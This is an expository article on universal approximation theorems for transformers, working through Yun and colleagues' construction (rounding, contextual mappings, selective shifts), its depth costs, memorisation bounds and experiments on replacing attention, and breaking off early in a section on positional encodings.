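# Universal approximation theorems for transformers and the components each proof needs

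## Universal approximation and the parts of a transformer

A transformer is a neural network that turns one sequence of vectors into another. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced it for machine translation, and large language models now use it. A universal approximation theorem for transformers states that they can approximate every function in some broad class of sequence-to-sequence functions as closely as desired. Mathematicians have proved many such theorems since 2019, using different parts of the architecture. Some proofs stack many attention and feed-forward layers, some use a single attention layer, and some use almost no feed-forward part. This variety raises the question of which parts are necessary and what each contributes.

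### The classical theorems

The subject began with simpler networks. A network with one hidden layer takes a vector $x$ of $d$ numbers and computes

$$G(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{N}\alpha_j\,\sigma(w_j^{\top}x+\theta_j).$$

Here $N$ is the number of hidden units, the vectors $w_j$ and numbers $\alpha_j$ are weights, the $\theta_j$ are thresholds, and $\sigma$ is a fixed function of one variable, the activation. In *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, Cybenko (1989) took $\sigma$ to be continuous and sigmoidal, meaning that $\sigma(t)$ tends to 0 as $t\to-\infty$ and to 1 as $t\to+\infty$. Cybenko proved that for every continuous function $f$ on the unit cube and every $\varepsilon>0$, some sum $G$ of this form satisfies $|G(x)-f(x)|<\varepsilon$ for every $x$ in the cube. The theorem sets no limit on $N$ or on the size of the weights.

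The proof is by contradiction and does not show how to find the weights. If the sums $G$ could not approximate some continuous function arbitrarily well, standard results of functional analysis would give a nonzero signed measure against which every $\sigma(w^{\top}x+\theta)$ integrates to zero. Cybenko then multiplies the input of $\sigma$ by an ever larger factor. In the limit, each unit becomes a step function, equal to 1 on one side of a hyperplane and 0 on the other, so the measure vanishes on every half-space. A Fourier argument shows that only the zero measure has this property. Many transformer proofs also scale up weights until a smooth function behaves like a step.

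Hornik (1991) showed in *Approximation Capabilities of Multilayer Feedforward Networks* that the activation need not be sigmoidal. Any continuous, bounded and nonconstant activation works on any compact (closed and bounded) set of inputs. This result does not cover ReLU, the function $\max(0,t)$ that the original transformer uses, because ReLU is unbounded. Leshno, Lin and colleagues (1993) extended the result to locally bounded, piecewise continuous activations in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks With a Nonpolynomial Activation Function Can Approximate Any Function*. They proved that a network with one hidden layer and such an activation is universal exactly when the activation is not a polynomial. A polynomial activation of degree $k$ fails because the network can produce only polynomials of degree at most $k$, however many units it has. Thresholds matter too, because a network with sine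 activation and no thresholds can produce only odd functions and so cannot approximate the cosine.

These theorems cover sequences in a crude sense, since one can write a sequence of $n$ tokens, each a vector of $d$ numbers, as a single vector of $dn$ numbers and feed it to an ordinary network. Such a network has separate weights for every position, whereas a transformer applies the same weights at every position and its tokens interact only through scores computed for pairs of tokens. Universality therefore does not carry over automatically.

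### The transformer block

Let $X$ be the $d\times n$ matrix whose columns $x_1,\dots,x_n$ are the tokens. Yun, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2019), in *Are Transformers Universal Approximators of Sequence-to-Sequence Functions?*, define a transformer block as an attention layer followed by a feed-forward layer:

$$\mathrm{Attn}(X)=X+\sum_{i=1}^{h}W_O^iW_V^iX\cdot\mathrm{softmax}\big[(W_K^iX)^{\top}W_Q^iX\big]$$

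$$\mathrm{Block}(X)=\mathrm{Attn}(X)+W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_1\,\mathrm{Attn}(X)+b_1\mathbf 1_n^{\top}\big)+b_2\mathbf 1_n^{\top}$$

Each of the $h$ terms in the sum is an attention head. Its matrices $W_K$ and $W_Q$, both $m\times d$, map each token to a key and a query of length $m$, the head size. The inner product of token $k$'s key with token $j$'s query is a score, and the softmax turns the scores in column $j$ into positive weights $a_{1j},\dots,a_{nj}$ that sum to 1. The head then adds to token $j$ the vector $\sum_k a_{kj}W_OW_Vx_k$, a weighted average of linearly transformed tokens. In the feed-forward layer, $W_1$ is $r\times d$ and $W_2$ is $d\times r$, where $r$ is the number of hidden units, and the vector of ones $\mathbf 1_n$ ensures that every token gets the same bias. The base model of Vaswani and colleagues has $d=512$, $h=8$, $m=64$ and $r=2048$.

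This block differs from the original in three ways, of which only the last is a real change. Vaswani and colleagues concatenate the outputs of the heads and multiply the result by one large matrix. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) shows that this equals a sum over heads, by cutting the large matrix into one slice per head. The original also divides the scores by $\sqrt m$, a factor that $W_Q$ can absorb. Finally, Yun and colleagues leave out layer normalisation, which rescales each token after every layer, to simplify the analysis. Their theorem therefore applies to a network that is similar, but not identical, to the one engineers train.

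Only attention moves information between tokens. Without attention layers, output token $j$ depends only on $x_j$, however deep or wide the rest of the network is, so the network cannot compute even the average of two tokens. Attention also has a weakness, which is clearest in a sequence of length one. The softmax of a single score is always 1, so the attention layer reduces to a linear map, $x+\sum_iW_O^iW_V^ix$. In longer sequences the layer is nonlinear, but only because the averaging weights depend on the input.

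The feed-forward layer, by contrast, processes each token separately. With a large enough $r$, it can approximate any continuous function of a single token on a compact set, by the theorem of Leshno and colleagues.

The skip connections are the terms $X$ and $\mathrm{Attn}(X)$ that each layer adds back to its own output. Because of them, setting every $W_O^i$ to zero turns an attention layer into the identity, and setting $W_2$ and $b_2$ to zero does the same for a feed-forward layer. A stack of alternating layers can therefore act like, say, twenty attention layers followed by fifty feed-forward layers. Yun and colleagues use this in their proof. A run of attention layers computes a contextual mapping, which gives each token a value that identifies both the token and the sequence around it. A run of feed-forward layers then converts those values into the desired outputs.

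### Permutation equivariance

The block formula does not use a token's position in the sequence. To make this precise, let $P$ be a permutation matrix, so that $XP$ has the same columns as $X$ in a different order. A function $f$ is permutation equivariant if $f(XP)=f(X)P$ for every $P$, meaning that reordering the input tokens only reorders the output tokens in the same way.

Yun and colleagues prove in a few lines that every transformer block has this property. Write $S=(W_KX)^{\top}W_QX$ for the score matrix of one head. On the input $XP$ the score matrix becomes $P^{\top}SP$. The softmax acts on each column separately and does not depend on the order of the entries, so $\mathrm{softmax}[P^{\top}SP]=P^{\top}\mathrm{softmax}[S]P$. Because $PP^{\top}$ is the identity, the head's output is

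$$W_OW_VXP\cdot P^{\top}\mathrm{softmax}[S]P=\big(W_OW_VX\,\mathrm{softmax}[S]\big)P.$$

Summing over heads and adding the skip term $XP$ gives $\mathrm{Attn}(XP)=\mathrm{Attn}(X)P$. The feed-forward layer applies the same function to every column, so it also commutes with $P$. A composition of equivariant maps is equivariant, so adding layers cannot remove the restriction.

A small example has two tokens of one number each, a single head whose four weights all equal 1, and no feed-forward layer. On the input $(0,1)$, token 1 has query 0, so both of its scores are 0, its attention weights are ½ and ½, and its output is $0+0.5=0.5$. Token 2 has scores 0 and 1, so its attention weights are 0.269 and 0.731, and its output is $1+0.731=1.731$. On the input $(1,0)$, the output is $(1.731,\,0.5)$, which is the first output with its entries swapped.

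Suppose the target is the function that keeps the first token and erases the second, $f(x_1,x_2)=(x_1,0)$. An equivariant network that outputs $(a,b)$ on $(0,1)$ must output $(b,a)$ on $(1,0)$. The targets for these two inputs are $(0,0)$ and $(1,0)$, so $b$ would have to be close to both 0 and 1, and the network errs by at least ½ on one of the inputs. The same conflict arises for almost every pair of inputs $(s,t)$ and $(t,s)$, so the average error stays large too.

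Vaswani and colleagues add to each token a vector encoding its position, which removes the restriction. The causal mask in their decoder, which stops a token from attending to later ones, also breaks the symmetry. With the mask, the head in the example maps $(0,1)$ to $(0,\,1.731)$ but $(1,0)$ to $(2,\,0.5)$.

### Average and worst-case error

How close a network comes to its target depends on the yardstick. The average error of a network $g$ against a target $f$ is

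$$d_p(f,g)=\Big(\int\|f(X)-g(X)\|_p^p\,dX\Big)^{1/p},\qquad 1\le p<\infty,$$

and the worst-case error is $\sup_X\|f(X)-g(X)\|$, the largest deviation at any input. On a bounded domain a small worst-case error forces a small average error. The converse fails. Let the target be the zero function on $[0,1]$, and let the network output a triangular spike of height 1 and base $\delta$, centred at ½. With $p=1$ the average error is $\delta/2$, which goes to zero as the spike narrows, while the worst-case error stays at 1. However small $\delta$ becomes, every network in this family is wrong by 1 at the point ½. A single point has measure zero (no length, area or volume), so the integral does not register it.

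For discontinuous targets, the gap between worst-case and average error is unavoidable. Hornik considers the function equal to 0 on $(-1,0)$ and to 1 on $(0,1)$. Any continuous function deviates from it by at least ½ somewhere near the jump. But two ReLU units can form a ramp of width $\delta$ across the jump, with an average error of $\delta/4$. Cybenko found the same limit in classification. The total measure of misclassified points can be arbitrarily small, but the theorem does not guarantee where they lie.

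This matters for transformers because the inputs a construction doesn't handle tend to form small sets. The construction of Yun and colleagues rounds tokens to a grid and does not handle sequences in which two rounded tokens coincide. The share of the input space these sequences fill shrinks to zero as the grid becomes finer, so leaving them out has little effect on the average error. But ordinary text often repeats words. A language model with a finite vocabulary can also receive only finitely many different sequences of a given length, and a finite set of points has measure zero in the space of all $d\times n$ matrices. An average-error theorem alone therefore guarantees nothing about any particular sentence.

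Papers differ in how they measure approximation error. Yun and colleagues state their theorem for $d_p$, whereas *On the Expressive Power of Transformers for Maxout Networks* (2026) uses worst-case error. The survey *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures* (Abbasi and Hooshmand, 2025) defines universality by worst-case error but counts Yun and colleagues' result as universal, although the result as stated does not meet that definition.

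### Softmax and hardmax

The softmax turns scores $z_1,\dots,z_n$ into weights $e^{z_k}/\sum_l e^{z_l}$. Every weight is positive, so a softmax head always mixes in a little of every token. For many proofs, a head that picks out exactly one token is more convenient. The hardmax makes this possible by putting all the weight on the highest score. If several scores tie for the highest, it splits the weight equally among them.

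Softmax approaches hardmax as the scores are scaled up. With two scores that differ by $g$, multiplying both by $\lambda$ gives the higher one the weight $1/(1+e^{-\lambda g})$. For $g=0.1$, that weight is 0.525 at $\lambda=1$, 0.731 at $\lambda=10$ and 0.99995 at $\lambda=100$. The factor $\lambda$ needs no new component, since $W_Q$ can absorb it. A common strategy is therefore to build a network with hardmax and then replace hardmax with softmax at a large $\lambda$.

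Replacing hardmax with softmax is delicate near ties. Hardmax is discontinuous, because two tied scores each get weight ½, but any gap between them, however small, changes the weights to 1 and 0. Softmax is continuous, and *Learning Theory of Transformers* (2026) shows that the absolute changes in its weights add up to at most twice the largest change in any score. Whatever the value of $\lambda$, two scores $1/\lambda$ apart receive weights of 0.731 and 0.269, where hardmax would give 1 and 0. Raising $\lambda$ therefore shrinks the range of inputs on which the two disagree, but not the size of the disagreement. This is harmless for average error, but a worst-case theorem has to keep the relevant scores apart, show that errors near ties are harmless, or work with softmax directly.

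Very steep attention can also make training difficult. Vaswani and colleagues scale down their attention scores because they suspect that large scores push the softmax into regions where its gradients are extremely small.

### Five questions for each theorem

Universality means that suitable weights exist, but it doesn't guarantee that training will find them. It also differs from Turing completeness, which concerns computation on discrete symbols rather than approximating functions on a continuum. Yun and colleagues point out that neither property implies the other.

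Two theorems may both conclude that "transformers are universal" and still have little in common. Five questions make them comparable:

1. Which functions does the theorem cover? The class may contain all continuous functions on a compact domain or only the permutation equivariant ones, and the sequence length may be fixed or free.
2. Is the error an average or a worst case?
3. Which layers and heads does the proof use, and for what? Any linear map placed before or between the attention layers counts as well, since a map that acts on the whole sequence can mix tokens without any attention.
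4. Where does information about position come from? It may enter through added vectors, through a mask, or through weights that differ from one position to the next.
5. How large is the network? The answer involves the depth, the numbers $h$, $m$ and $r$, and the size of the weights, all as functions of the tolerance $\varepsilon$, the dimension $d$ and the length $n$.

Cybenko's theorem applies to a sequence written out as one long vector, with each output number treated separately. It shows that a network with one hidden layer and no attention can approximate every continuous function on the cube, with the error measured at the worst input. Position information comes from each input coordinate having its own weight. The theorem does not bound the size of the network.

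## Deep stacks of attention and feed-forward layers: the first theorem

Yun and colleagues proved the first universal approximation theorem for transformers in December 2019. Their Theorem 2 applies to any continuous, permutation equivariant function $f$ that maps $d\times n$ matrices to $d\times n$ matrices and has compact support, meaning that $f$ is zero outside some bounded region. For every such $f$, every $p$ with $1\le p<\infty$ and every $\varepsilon>0$, some stack $g$ of transformer blocks satisfies $d_p(f,g)\le\varepsilon$. Each block has two attention heads of size 1 and a feed-forward layer with four hidden units.

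Each of these small blocks has $17d+4$ weights by the block formula, whatever the length $n$ and the tolerance $\varepsilon$. A closer approximation therefore requires more blocks, and the theorem sets no limit on their number. A companion theorem adds positional encodings and drops the equivariance condition.

The proof goes from $f$ to $g$ in three steps. The first replaces $f$ by a function $\bar f$ that is constant on each cell of a fine grid. The second builds a modified transformer $\bar g$, with hardmax in place of softmax and a special activation in place of ReLU, that agrees with $\bar f$ on almost the whole input space. The third turns $\bar g$ into an ordinary transformer $g$. Each step adds at most $\varepsilon/3$ of average error, so the total is at most $\varepsilon$ by the triangle inequality.

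### From a continuous function to a finite table

After rescaling, we can assume that $f$ is zero outside the cube of matrices with entries between 0 and 1. We cut the range of every entry into intervals of width $\delta$, where $1/\delta$ is a whole number, which divides the cube into $(1/\delta)^{dn}$ small cubes. We define $\bar f$ to be constant on each small cube, with the value of $f$ at the centre. A continuous function with compact support is uniformly continuous, so when $\delta$ is small, $f$ varies little within each small cube and $\bar f$ is close to $f$ everywhere.

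The new function is still permutation equivariant, because reordering columns maps the centre of each small cube to the centre of the reordered cube. It can be written as a finite table with one entry $A_L$, a $d\times n$ output matrix, for each corner $L$ of the grid. The rest of the proof builds a transformer that looks up entries in this table.

The feed-forward layers round each coordinate down to a multiple of $\delta$, using one layer for each interval. The layer for the interval from $k\delta$ to $(k+1)\delta$ computes $t$, the coordinate minus $k\delta$. If $0\le t<\delta$, it subtracts $t$ from the coordinate, and otherwise it leaves the coordinate unchanged. With $\delta=1/4$, the value 0.68 lies in the third interval, where $t=0.18$, and the layer moves it to 0.5. Rounding all $d$ coordinates takes $d/\delta$ layers. Another $d$ layers replace any coordinate outside the range from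 0 to 1 with a large negative number, so that later layers can output zero for those inputs.

### Contextual mappings

A feed-forward layer cannot look up the table by itself, since it processes one token at a time and the right output depends on the whole sequence. Yun and colleagues illustrate this with the sentences "I am happy" and "I am Bob". Suppose the target function assigns "I" the output 1 in the first sentence and 0 in the second. The two tokens are identical vectors, so an earlier layer has to make them different before a token-wise network can give them different outputs.

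A contextual mapping does this for all tokens at once. Let $\mathcal L$ be a finite set of sequences. A map $q$ that assigns to each $L$ in $\mathcal L$ a row of $n$ numbers is a contextual mapping if it meets two conditions:

1. Within each sequence, the $n$ numbers in $q(L)$ are all different.
2. For two different sequences $L$ and $L'$, no number in $q(L)$ also occurs in $q(L')$.

For the two sentences, $q$ could return 1, 2, 3 for "I am happy" and 4, 5, 6 for "I am Bob". The number 4 then stands for "the word *I* in the sentence *I am Bob*", and a token-wise network can map it to whatever output the target requires. *Are Transformers with One Layer Self-Attention Using Low-Rank Weight Matrices Universal Approximators?* (Kajitsuka and Sato, 2023) calls such a number a context id. The ids only have to differ from one another; they need not carry meaning or place similar sentences near each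 other.

A stack of equivariant blocks cannot meet the second condition for every pair of sequences, because reordering a sequence only reorders its ids. Yun and colleagues therefore require the condition only for sequences that are not reorderings of each other. This weaker condition is enough, since an equivariant target's output on one ordering determines its output on all the others.

### The selective shift

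Attention layers have to compute the context ids. The construction first reduces each token to a single number. A rounded token $x$ has $d$ coordinates on the grid, and the weighted sum

$$z=u^{\top}x,\qquad u=(1,\ \delta^{-1},\ \delta^{-2},\ \dots,\ \delta^{-d+1}),$$

reads them as the digits of one number. For $d=2$ and $\delta=0.1$, the token $(0.3,\,0.7)$ becomes $0.3+7=7.3$. Different grid tokens give different numbers, and the possible values run in steps of $\delta$ from 0 to $\delta^{-d+1}-\delta$. There are $D=\delta^{-d}$ of them.

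Consider one hardmax head of size 1 that works on these numbers. Let the key and the value of token $k$ both be $z_k$, and let the query of token $j$ be $z_j-b$, where $b$ is a fixed bias. The score of token $k$ for token $j$ is then $z_k(z_j-b)$. If $z_j>b$, the score grows with $z_k$, so the hardmax selects the token with the largest number. If $z_j<b$, the factor $z_j-b$ is negative and the hardmax selects the smallest. The output of the head at token $j$ is therefore

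$$\psi_b(z)_j=\begin{cases}\max_k z_k & \text{if } z_j>b,\\ \min_k z_k & \text{if } z_j<b.\end{cases}$$

The block formula in the previous section has no query bias. If every token has an extra coordinate equal to 1, $W_Q$ can multiply that coordinate by $-b$ to add a bias of $-b$ to the query.

A single head of this kind changes every token, by the maximum or by the minimum. The proof needs to change one chosen token and leave the others alone, and this is why each block has two heads. Take a second head with a larger bias $b'$ and subtract its output from that of the first. For a token above both thresholds the difference is maximum minus maximum, and for a token below both it is minimum minus minimum. Only a token between the thresholds receives something other than zero:

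$$\psi_b(z)_j-\psi_{b'}(z)_j=\begin{cases}\max_k z_k-\min_k z_k & \text{if } b<z_j<b',\\ 0 & \text{if } z_j<b \text{ or } z_j>b'.\end{cases}$$

Yun and colleagues call this operation a selective shift. They multiply the difference by $D$ and add the result to the token's first coordinate. Since the first entry of $u$ is 1, this raises $z_j$ by $D(\max_k z_k-\min_k z_k)$.

The construction then sweeps through the possible grid values $l$ from smallest to largest, using one attention layer for each, with thresholds $l-\delta/2$ and $l+\delta/2$. If the sequence contains a token with the number $l$, the layer shifts it. Otherwise, the layer has no effect. The weights are fixed before the input is known, so the sweep has to include every possible value, and it takes $D=\delta^{-d}$ layers even for a sequence of two tokens. No layer shifts a token a second time, because different grid values lie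 at least $\delta$ apart, so a shift adds at least $D\delta=\delta^{-d+1}$, which moves the token above all the remaining grid values.

Take $d=1$, $n=2$ and $\delta=1/4$, so that $D=4$ and the grid values are 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. Start with the rounded sequence $(0,\,0.25)$. The layer for the value 0 adds $4\times(0.25-0)=1$ to the first token, which gives $(1,\,0.25)$. The maximum is now 1 and the minimum is 0.25, so the layer for 0.25 adds $4\times(1-0.25)=3$ to the second token, which gives $(1,\,3.25)$. The layers for 0.5 and 0.75 change nothing because no token falls in their windows.

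After the sweep, the largest number in a sequence identifies the whole sequence up to order. Write the original numbers in increasing order as $l_1<\dots<l_n$ and the shifted ones as $\tilde l_1,\dots,\tilde l_n$. The sweep computes

$$\tilde l_1=l_1+D(l_n-l_1),\qquad \tilde l_j=l_j+D(\tilde l_{j-1}-l_j)\quad\text{for } j\ge 2.$$

Division with remainder reverses this. In units of $\delta$, every $l_j$ is a whole number between 0 and $D-1$, so dividing $\tilde l_n$ by $D$ leaves the remainder $l_n$. The quotient is $\tilde l_{n-1}-l_n$, so adding $l_n$ to it gives $\tilde l_{n-1}$, and the procedure repeats down to $l_1$. In the example, 3.25 is 13 units. Dividing 13 by 4 gives quotient 3 and remainder 1, so $l_2$ is 1 unit and $\tilde l_1$ is $3+1=4$ units. Dividing 4 by 4 leaves remainder 0, so $l_1=0$, and 3.25 could have come only from the tokens 0 and 0.25.

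The smaller numbers do not yet identify the sequence, because $\tilde l_1$ depends only on the smallest and largest tokens. For example, the first token becomes 3 in both $(0,\,0.25,\,0.75)$ and $(0,\,0.5,\,0.75)$. One more attention layer fixes this. Its single head, with bias 0, returns the maximum to every token, and the layer adds that maximum multiplied by $\delta^{-(n+1)d}$. This shifts two sequences with different maxima apart by more than the spread of the numbers within either one, so they cannot share an id. The total is now $\delta^{-d}+1$ attention layers.

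In the example, the factor is $4^3=64$, and $(1,\,3.25)$ becomes $(209,\,211.25)$, since $64\times3.25=208$. Six unordered pairs of different grid values exist, and all twelve ids differ:

| Rounded pair | After the selective shifts | After the final layer |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0.25) | (1, 3.25) | (209, 211.25) |
| (0, 0.5) | (2, 6.5) | (418, 422.5) |
| (0, 0.75) | (3, 9.75) | (627, 633.75) |
| (0.25, 0.5) | (1.25, 3.5) | (225.25, 227.5) |
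| (0.25, 0.75) | (2.25, 6.75) | (434.25, 438.75) |
| (0.5, 0.75) | (1.5, 3.75) | (241.5, 243.75) |

Reversing the input reverses the ids, as equivariance demands: $(0.25,\,0)$ ends as $(211.25,\,209)$.

### Sequences with repeated tokens

The derivation assumed that the rounded tokens are all different. Equal tokens fall into the same window and move together, and the maximum and minimum do not depend on how often a value occurs. With $\delta=1/4$, the sweep turns $(0,\,0,\,0.25)$ into $(1,\,1,\,3.25)$ and $(0,\,0.25,\,0.25)$ into $(1,\,3.25,\,3.25)$. The two sequences have the same maximum, so the token 0 ends with the same id in both. But an equivariant target can require different outputs for the token 0 in the two sequences, for example if it outputs the sum of all tokens at every position.

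Yun and colleagues show that the ids of sequences with distinct tokens all lie in one interval, and that the ids of sequences with a repeated token lie outside it. They do not try to separate the sequences with a repeated token. In the two-token example, the interval runs from 209 to 633.75, and the largest repeated pair, $(0.75,\,0.75)$, has id 48.75. The later layers output zero for everything outside the interval, so the network's error on sequences with a repeated token is the distance of $\bar f$ from zero.

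Average error permits this because the inputs in question fill little of the cube. Two given tokens round to the same grid point on a share $\delta^d$ of the input space, and a sequence has $n(n-1)/2$ pairs of tokens. If the outputs of $\bar f$ have size at most $B$, the average error from repeated tokens is at most

$$B\left(\tfrac{n(n-1)}{2}\,\delta^{d}\right)^{1/p},$$

which goes to zero with $\delta$. How small $\delta$ has to be depends on the length. For $d=2$ and $\delta=0.1$ there are 100 grid points for a token, and about 3 percent of three-token sequences contain a repeat. With thirteen tokens on the same grid, more than half do. Alberti, Dern and colleagues (2023), in *Sumformer*, later proved universality for worst-case error, which allows no such exceptions.

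### From ids to outputs

Once every token has its own context id, feed-forward layers can finish the lookup. The construction uses one layer per id. The layer for id $c$ tests whether $u^{\top}x$ lies within $\delta/2$ of $c$. If so, it adds the difference between the desired output and the current token; otherwise it adds nothing. Suppose in the example the table assigns the outputs 5 and −2 to the sequence $(0,\,0.25)$. One layer tests for 209 and adds −204, and another tests for 211.25 and adds −213.25. The twelve ids in the table above need twelve such layers.

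What remains is to return to the standard components. The special activations are piecewise linear functions with at most three pieces, of which at least one is constant, and they may jump. The test in the last step is an example, since it equals 1 on an interval from $a$ to $b$ and 0 elsewhere. Four ReLU units reproduce it except on two short ramps of width $\eta$:

$$\tfrac1\eta\big[\mathrm{ReLU}(t-a+\eta)-\mathrm{ReLU}(t-a)-\mathrm{ReLU}(t-b+\eta)+\mathrm{ReLU}(t-b)\big].$$

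The theorem uses four hidden units because the modified network needs only one special unit per layer, and each special unit becomes four ReLUs.

The proof then replaces the hardmax with a softmax whose scores are multiplied by a large factor. Rounding keeps the numbers $z_k$ at whole multiples of $\delta$ throughout the sweep, so different keys are at least $\delta$ apart. The thresholds lie halfway between grid values, so every query is at least $\delta/2$ away from zero. Scores for different keys therefore differ by at least $\delta^2/2$, and a single large factor works for all rounded inputs. Equal keys tie, but their values are also equal, so the tie does not affect the average.

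Rounding fails on some inputs because a continuous network cannot jump from one grid value to the next. Entries that fall on a ramp between grid values take intermediate values, and the theorem does not control the output there. The share of such inputs is at most $dn\eta/\delta$, which vanishes as $\eta$ shrinks. Like inputs with repeated tokens, they affect the average error very little, but the theorem does not bound the worst-case error.

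### The number of blocks

The three stages differ enormously in depth. Rounding takes $d/\delta+d$ feed-forward layers and the contextual mapping $\delta^{-d}+1$ attention layers. The last stage needs a layer for each token of each sequence in the table, counting reorderings once. The grid has $(1/\delta)^{dn}$ sequences, so this number is of order

$$n\,\frac{(1/\delta)^{dn}}{n!}.$$

For two-dimensional tokens, sequences of length three and $\delta=0.1$, rounding takes 22 layers, the contextual mapping takes 101, and the last stage takes about $3\times10^6/6=500{,}000$. At 38 weights per block, the network has about 19 million weights for an input of six numbers. This count already includes a saving from equivariance, which Kim, Kim and Mozafari (2023), in *Provable Memorization Capacity of Transformers*, put at a factor of $(n-1)!$, or 2 in this case.

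Yun and colleagues argue that no construction can do much better in the worst case. The entries of the table are arbitrary apart from equivariance, so about $n(1/\delta)^{dn}/n!$ output tokens can vary independently. A network family that reproduces every such table has to store that many independent values, which they say requires a number of parameters of the same order. Since each block has a fixed number of parameters, the number of blocks must grow equally fast. This argument applies to arbitrary tables, and a smooth or otherwise structured target may need far fewer blocks. Later papers work out rates for such targets.

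Even for arbitrary tables, the argument holds only if each parameter stores a limited amount of information. In *On the Optimal Memorization Capacity of Transformers*, Kajitsuka and Sato (2024) studied how many parameters a transformer needs to memorise $N$ sequences of length $n$, meaning to output a prescribed class label at every token. They assumed that different tokens lie a minimum distance apart, as grid points do. Up to logarithmic factors, $\sqrt{nN}$ parameters are sufficient, and they are necessary if the attention layers use hardmax. Whether fewer would be enough with softmax is an open question. For the 500,000 outputs in the example, $\sqrt{nN}$ is about 700.

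Fewer parameters are enough because each one is stored with more precision. Each may need about $\sqrt{nN}$ bits, so the total is again of order $nN$ bits, which no method of storing arbitrary labels can avoid. Yun and colleagues are right about the amount of information, but the number of parameters can be much smaller than theirs. The smaller number is still exponential in $dn$, with half the exponent.

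The number of attention layers, by contrast, comes from the proof's sweep through all the values a token might take, and the problem does not require so many. BERT-Base, a language model that Google released in 2018, has 12 layers and represents each token with 768 numbers. For tokens of that size, with only two grid values per coordinate, the sweep would take $2^{768}$ attention layers, a number with 232 digits. Kim and colleagues replaced the sweep with a contextual mapping that uses a number of attention layers proportional to $n$. Kajitsuka and Sato, who attribute the depth to the treatment of softmax as an approximate hardmax, reduced the number of attention layers to one.

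### The division of labour

In this proof, the feed-forward layers store the whole table of outputs. The attention weights depend on $d$, $n$ and $\delta$ but not on the target function $f$, so the same sweep works for every $f$.

The memorisation results suggest that this split reflects the problem and not only the method of proof. Kajitsuka and Sato showed that about $\sqrt N$ parameters suffice to output one label per sequence, with almost no dependence on the length, but that the lower bound with hardmax attention rises to about $\sqrt{nN}$ when the network has to label every token. Since identifying the sequences is equally hard in both tasks, they conclude that the bottleneck is the feed-forward part, which has to attach a label to each id. Their construction identifies the sequences with a single attention layer that only averages.

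Trained networks show a similar pattern, though less cleanly. Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025), in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, trained transformers in which some weights kept their random initial values. One task was to memorise about 262,000 random associations between keys and values. Accuracy was 19 percent with the feed-forward weights frozen, 69 percent with the query and key weights frozen, and 100 percent with everything trained. Freezing the feed-forward weights leaves about half as many trainable parameters as freezing the query and key weights, but the network also stored half as much per trainable parameter (1.13 bits against 2.25). On a retrieval task, which requires finding a key earlier in the input and returning its value, accuracy stayed at 100 percent with the feed-forward weights frozen. The fully trained network stored the most in the memorisation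 task, at 2.98 bits per parameter, so both kinds of layer contribute to memory in practice.

### Replacing attention in BERT

The proof uses attention only to compute the contextual mapping, so Yun and colleagues remark that any other component that can compute one would also work. *A unified framework for establishing the universal approximation of transformer-type architectures* (2025) develops this idea into a general theorem for architectures that alternate token-wise maps with any family of mixing layers that can distinguish tokens.

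Yun and colleagues also tested mixing layers that need less computation than attention. They replaced the attention in BERT-Base's blocks with one of three alternatives. The first gives every token the plain average of all tokens. The second, a bilinear projection, mixes positions with a learned matrix, and the third, a separable convolution, combines neighbouring positions with learned weights. Both the matrix and the weights are the same for every input. Yun and colleagues measured how often the networks correctly predicted a masked word, which is BERT's training task. They then fine-tuned the networks on MNLI, a benchmark for classifying whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

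| Mixing layer | Masked-word accuracy (%) | MNLI accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 28 | 66 |
| Bilinear projection | 59 | 72.3 |
| Separable convolution | 60 | 73 |
| Attention | 63 | 78.2 |

Learned but fixed mixing comes within three or four points of attention on masked words, and within about five or six on MNLI. Plain averaging does far worse on masked words. These results cannot show how well each layer computes contextual mappings, because the experiment measured accuracy after training. A network can give every token in every sentence its own id and still predict badly, since the ids only have to differ. Moreover, Kajitsuka and Sato's construction shows that plain averaging, after a suitable feed-forward network, is enough to identify sequences. The 28 percent is therefore little evidence about which weights exist. It reflects the weights reached by training a network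 of BERT's size. Kajitsuka and Sato likewise suggest that the advantages of attention lie in optimisation and generalisation.

Yun and colleagues also tried replacing attention with convolutions only in the blocks nearest the input. Replacing it in the first one or two blocks improved the results, but replacing it in more blocks made them worse. Li, Tai and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?*, found something similar in language models that predict the next word. Halfway through training, they selected the quarter of the heads whose attention weights varied least from input to input, mostly in the earlier layers, and fixed those weights at their average. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose by 0.77 percent in a model with 124 million parameters and 0.51 percent in one with a billion.

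Fixing the weights in every layer hurts performance more. In *Deconstructing Attention*, Xue, Moosavi and Aletras (2025) trained models of about 500 million parameters that differed only in their mixing layers. A model with no mixing between tokens scored near chance on most of seven language understanding tasks. Models with attention patterns that were the same for every input kept over 92 percent of the average accuracy of standard attention. That percentage overstates how well they did, because random guessing already gives an average accuracy of 39.9 percent. Models that alternated simplified layers with standard ones did much better, and many matched or exceeded the standard model.

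The contrast is sharpest on Dong and colleagues' retrieval task, where a network with a fixed random mixing matrix in place of attention answered 11 percent of the questions correctly and a network with frozen random query and key weights answered 97 percent. The fixed-mixing network had matched the standard transformer on ten-digit addition and on judging whether reviews were positive. In the network with frozen weights, attention still changed with the input because the scores are computed from the tokens. The selective shift also relies on input-dependent attention, since each head returns the largest or smallest token regardless of its position.

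## Positional encodings: why absolute ones suffice and relative ones can fail

The theorem of the previous section covers only permutation equivariant targets, which leaves out most functions of ordered text. In their Theorem 3, Yun and colleagues remove this restriction by adding a trainable $d\times n$ matrix $E$ to the input. For every continuous function $f$ from a compact set of $d\times n$ matrices to $d\times n$ matrices, every $p$ with $1\le p<\infty$ and every $\varepsilon>0$, some matrix $E$ and some stack $g$ of transformer blocks satisfy

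$$\Big(\int\|g(X+E)-f(X)\|_p^p\,dX\Big)^{1/p}\le\varepsilon.$$

The blocks are the same size as before. Column $j$ of $E$ is an absolute positional encoding, a vector that depends on the position $j$ but not on the token there.

### A separate interval for each position

After rescaling the inputs so that all entries lie between 0 and 1, the proof uses the matrix with entries

$$E_{ij}=j-1\qquad\text{for every row } i \text{ and every position } j.$$

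Adding $E$ increases each entry of token $j$ by $j-1$, so these entries now lie between $j-1$ and $j$. The same matrix works for every target, so the proof does not need $E$ to be trainable.

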